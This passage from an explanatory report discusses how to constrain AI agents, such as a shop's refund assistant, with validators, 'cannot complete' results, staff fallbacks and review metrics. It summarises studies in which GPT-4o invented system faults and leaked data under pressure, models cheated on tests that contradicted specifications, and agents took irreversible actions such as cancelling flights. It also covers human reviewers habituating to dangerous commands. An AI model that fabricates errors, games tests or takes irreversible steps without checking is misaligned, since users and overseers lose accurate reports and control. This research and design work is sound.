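These scenarios favored recovery, because Zhou and colleagues selected ones that the planning program could solve. The tolerance also compounds, so an overload could grow by about 48% over eight steps (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48) while every step passed. Some repairs have to make one thing worse temporarily, and SiLR would block them. All 689 scenarios in a separate set with two kinds of violation had a route that avoided this, but other systems may differ.

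SiLR also needs a simulator that predicts the result of each call exactly. A shop can test a reversal on a copy of its ledger, but the test can't show whether the bank will carry out the reversal.

SiLR guarantees that no new line becomes overloaded whatever the model proposes, but it doesn't guarantee recovery. A model could keep proposing tiny changes that pass every check without repairing anything. In a second test, on batteries in buildings, Gemma 3 12B recovered in 10 of 15 runs, compared with 14 or 15 for three other models. In one scenario, the gate accepted every call Gemma proposed, but Gemma never proposed the last call needed for recovery.

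### Leaving the model an honest way out

Sometimes the assistant can't complete a request and its instructions also forbid every honest way of refusing. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo tested this in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (June 2026), with GPT-4o in the role of a bank employee. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and the program blocked the step that the customer's request required.

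The researchers wrote nine levels of instructions. The first four included threats, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints about inventing excuses, but still allowed honest answers. In 360 turns at these levels, GPT-4o never invented a system fault. But it broke other rules, revealing data 62 times and stepping out of its role 26 times.

Later levels removed the remaining exits one by one, including citing a policy and taking back an earlier statement. GPT-4o invented faults in six of eight 60-turn sessions at two of these levels. Each of those six sessions had between 1 and 30 turns with an invented fault, the first occurring between turns 11 and 32. Once, the model blamed a slow hand-off to a "billing module", although its prompt mentioned only a loading screen.

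Giving the model the right answer didn't always stop this. In six single trials, the researchers added the customer's real balance partway through. GPT-4o used the balance when it hadn't yet invented anything, gave a hedged answer after one invented fault, and ignored it in all four trials where it had invented faults in at least two turns.

This evidence comes from one 2024 model, and eight sessions are too few to estimate a rate. The instructions were also deliberately severe. The harsher of the two levels included sample excuses and fragments of error messages, which the model sometimes completed.

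The incident that prompted the study is even less certain. In an uncontrolled test, a customer threatened to shut the assistant down, and the assistant replied with what looked like a Python error. Rodríguez and colleagues report that no such error existed in the system. But the text is formatted like an error from Tenacity, a common Python library for retries, so a real retry failure is hard to rule out. However, the memory addresses in the message contain the letter "w", which real ones can't. Nothing similar happened in the controlled sessions.

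#### Evidence from newer models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, usually without clearly explaining the conflict. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated.

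The researchers then added an instruction to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. The instruction called this "an acceptable outcome". No model cheated in 280 further attempts, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. The new text settled which instruction took priority and also permitted an unfinished result, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Zhong and colleagues' option to flag a task for a human, described earlier, had a similar effect on two OpenAI models.

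Ozer and Nti also found that three of the models cheated in 86% of attempts, instead of 68%, when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. This comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, but it suggests that retry messages should describe only the fault, without criticizing earlier attempts.

#### A "cannot complete" result

The refund assistant's output type should therefore include a "cannot complete" result, which the validator accepts in every state. The model could choose a reason from a short list, such as "cap reached" or "evidence missing". The program would check the reason against the ledger where it can, and would write the customer's message itself so that the message can't contain an invented fault.

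In Rodríguez and colleagues' study, the compliance officer, one of five bank roles, already had something like this, because its formal manner allowed replies such as "I am not authorised to comment". When the billing data was missing and the model could not step out of its role, the compliance officer was the only role that didn't invent faults.

The program can also avoid asking the model for something impossible. If 100 has already been refunded on order A17, the code can refuse another refund before calling the model.

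However, models don't reliably take an exit when they have one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one task and decline or question the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents canceled a flight before checking for a replacement, then reported that they couldn't rebook. Newer models may do better, but the program still needs its own limit and fallback for when the model doesn't stop.

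### How much work reaches the staff?

Sending cases to staff keeps the contract, but if a shop handles 100,000 requests a day and 2% reach the fallback, staff have to review 2,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 24 people reviewing for seven hours each.

If the staff can handle only 1,800 cases a day, the queue grows by 200 a day. After 30 days, it holds 6,000 cases, and a new customer waits more than three days. If staff take the oldest case first, every customer still gets an answer eventually, so the liveness property holds even though the wait keeps growing. If they take the newest first, some customers may never get an answer. The shop therefore needs a deadline for staff decisions as well as for the software.

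An outage is worse. If the model's provider is down for a day and every request goes to staff, they receive 100,000 cases. A team that handles 2,000 a day would need 50 days to clear them, even with no new cases.

#### Do people check carefully under load?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of testers blocked. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

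Other evidence is consistent with this. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code approved 27.9% of it early on and 42.4% later, while their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain some of this change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

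A refund queue may get more attention than these prompts, because its cases have already failed a check, whereas most permission requests are harmless. Anthropic's users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that people look more carefully when they have a real decision to make. The shop could show staff the photos and the ledger and ask them for an amount, rather than show them the model's last proposal with an "approve" button.

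*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When cases exceed that limit, the operator has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### What should operators measure?

A count of blocked violations can look good even when the system does very little, as with LeanGuard, which completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The shop also needs to measure useful work.

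| Measure | What to record | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback rate | Share of requests that reach the fallback, by type of request and reason | An outage, a new kind of request or a faulty rule |
| Repeated denials | Denials in a row and in total for each session, with the rule involved | The agent has no way to satisfy the rule |
| Completion | Share of valid claims paid correctly, from a sample that includes staff decisions | The layer is safe but not useful |
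| Staff review | Age of the oldest case, time per case, planted errors caught | Too many cases for careful review |

Repeated denials can also trigger the fallback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent gets a reason with each denial, so it can try something safer. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

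These limits allow for some false rejects. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000. If such errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one, so ending sessions at the first denial would wrongly stop more than half of them.

Completion rates should cover repeated runs of the same task, since an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) ran agents twice on each of 87 command-line tasks, with and without rules that trigger at points where earlier runs had gone wrong. One rule, for example, prompts the agent to restart a server so that the server keeps running after the agent finishes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks solved at least once barely changed, from 86.2% to 87.4%, but the share solved both times rose from 64.4% to 73.6%. The number of runs in which the agent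 gave up fell from 36 to 25, and the total cost rose by 48%.

The wording of these rules seems to matter. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra on 14 tasks, agents succeeded in 61% of runs with the specific instructions, 39% with none, and 36% with a general request to review the work at the same moments. The difference between specific and general instructions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), and Agarwal and Jain founded the company that develops the software. They also avoided repeating general denials in the comparison, because an agent can get stuck when it is repeatedly denied without a reason.
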